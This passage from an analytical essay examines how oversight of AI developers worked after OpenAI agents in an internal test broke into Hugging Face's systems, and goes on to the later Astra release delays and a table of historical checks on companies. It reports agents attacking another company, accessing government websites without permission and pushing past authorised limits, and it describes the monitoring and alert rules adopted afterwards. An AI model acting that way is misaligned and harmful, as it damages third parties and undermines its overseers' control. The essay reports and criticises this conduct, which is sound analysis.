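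Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. This slightly supports Buterin's view that defenders need good tools of their own. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies made contact.

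Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped, because its staff work with AI every day. A small hospital might have taken much longer to notice the same attack and might never have traced it to OpenAI.

OpenAI largely chose its own investigators. It hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, far more than outsiders normally see. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period left out the sighting in May and the alert of 27 June, so the outsiders could explain how the agents attacked but not why managers had let the test continue. The public knows about the missed warnings because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

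State officials took an interest only afterwards. In late August, about six weeks after the attack, the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can cover the weeks that OpenAI left out of the outside review.

### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored that work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks the company also did no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

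OpenAI also changed the rule for alerts. In June the staff on call let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Now, if an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. A competitor that skipped this considerable expense could spend the money on a better model.

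These changes are more convincing than a statement of regret because they require money and time. But OpenAI's announcement presents them as the company's own decisions and doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, which the company had earlier said was overseeing its review of the incident. Nobody outside management appears to have ordered the company to stop anything.

### Astra and its successor

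A separate worry about hacking led OpenAI to slow the release of a new model, Astra, on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of this kind of risk. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests the administration hadn't asked for the delay.

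OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed and the first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. The company says it greatly strengthened the protections before release. 27 days may have been enough for that work, or commercial pressure may have cut it short. Customers can't tell which happened, though an outsider with access to the test results could.

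The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a better example of self-restraint. On 28 September OpenAI said it would delay the model's planned October release. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within its authorised limits. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

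OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model shows that a leading developer's own researchers can object and win, even when their company wants something new to sell. It also shows that a company can decide within weeks, much faster than Congress has managed. The decision suggests that developers will sometimes give up revenue for safety.

However, this decision was easier than many later ones may be. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so customers had a product to use during the delay. The dangerous behaviour had also become public and embarrassing, and a release that went wrong a week later might have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did. The decision may still have been sincere, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do if a competitor were about to take most of its customers.

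Holding back a release also leaves the model inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Stopping training would test the companies' self-restraint much more than delaying a release.

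### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held the check | What it could stop | Did anyone use it? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Parliament | Almost anything, including the company's rule | Yes, in stages | 8 years to the first Act and 93 to the end of company rule |
| Standard Oil | Ohio's courts, then federal courts | The combination of companies | Yes. It evaded Ohio's order but obeyed the federal one | 21 years from the Sherman Act |
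| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | The chief executive's employment | Yes, but they had to reverse it | Reversed in 4 days |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The foundation and its safety committee | A release, or a director's appointment | No known use against management's wishes | Untested |
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Its own development | Anthropic announced no pause under it | Dropped after 29 months |
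| The test that led to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's staff | The test itself | Not in time | 23 days from the June alert to discovery |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers | Yes | 2 days from detection |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Its own training and release | Yes, temporarily | Released after 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own release | Yes | Within weeks of the planned release |

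Public authorities held the checks that overcame a company's resistance, and those checks took years. Parliament and the Supreme Court could act against a company because neither depended on it to survive. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to act, but they depended on the company's staff and investors, and they lost. A new agency for AI would need the legal power to block a model, and its budget and its officials' jobs would have to survive the first time it used that power against a popular company.

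The companies' own checks were much faster, but each worked only while management agreed with it. Hugging Face's check was the only one in the table that was both quick and independent, but it could stop only what was happening on the company's own servers. The courts that blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within weeks were also quick and independent, although they were restraining the government, not a developer.

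We can't infer how often checks work from the nine cases in the table, especially since all of them are famous. Suppose that checks work in 90 disputes out of 100, and that historians write about all ten failures but only five of the successes. Their readers would find that checks work in a third of cases. The AI cases may be biased in the other direction, because a developer has more reason to announce that it held back a model than that it overruled its safety staff. A fairer sample would include every occasion in a given year when a developer's safety staff objected to a training run or a release, along with what happened next. Only the developers could compile that list, and no law requires them to publish it.
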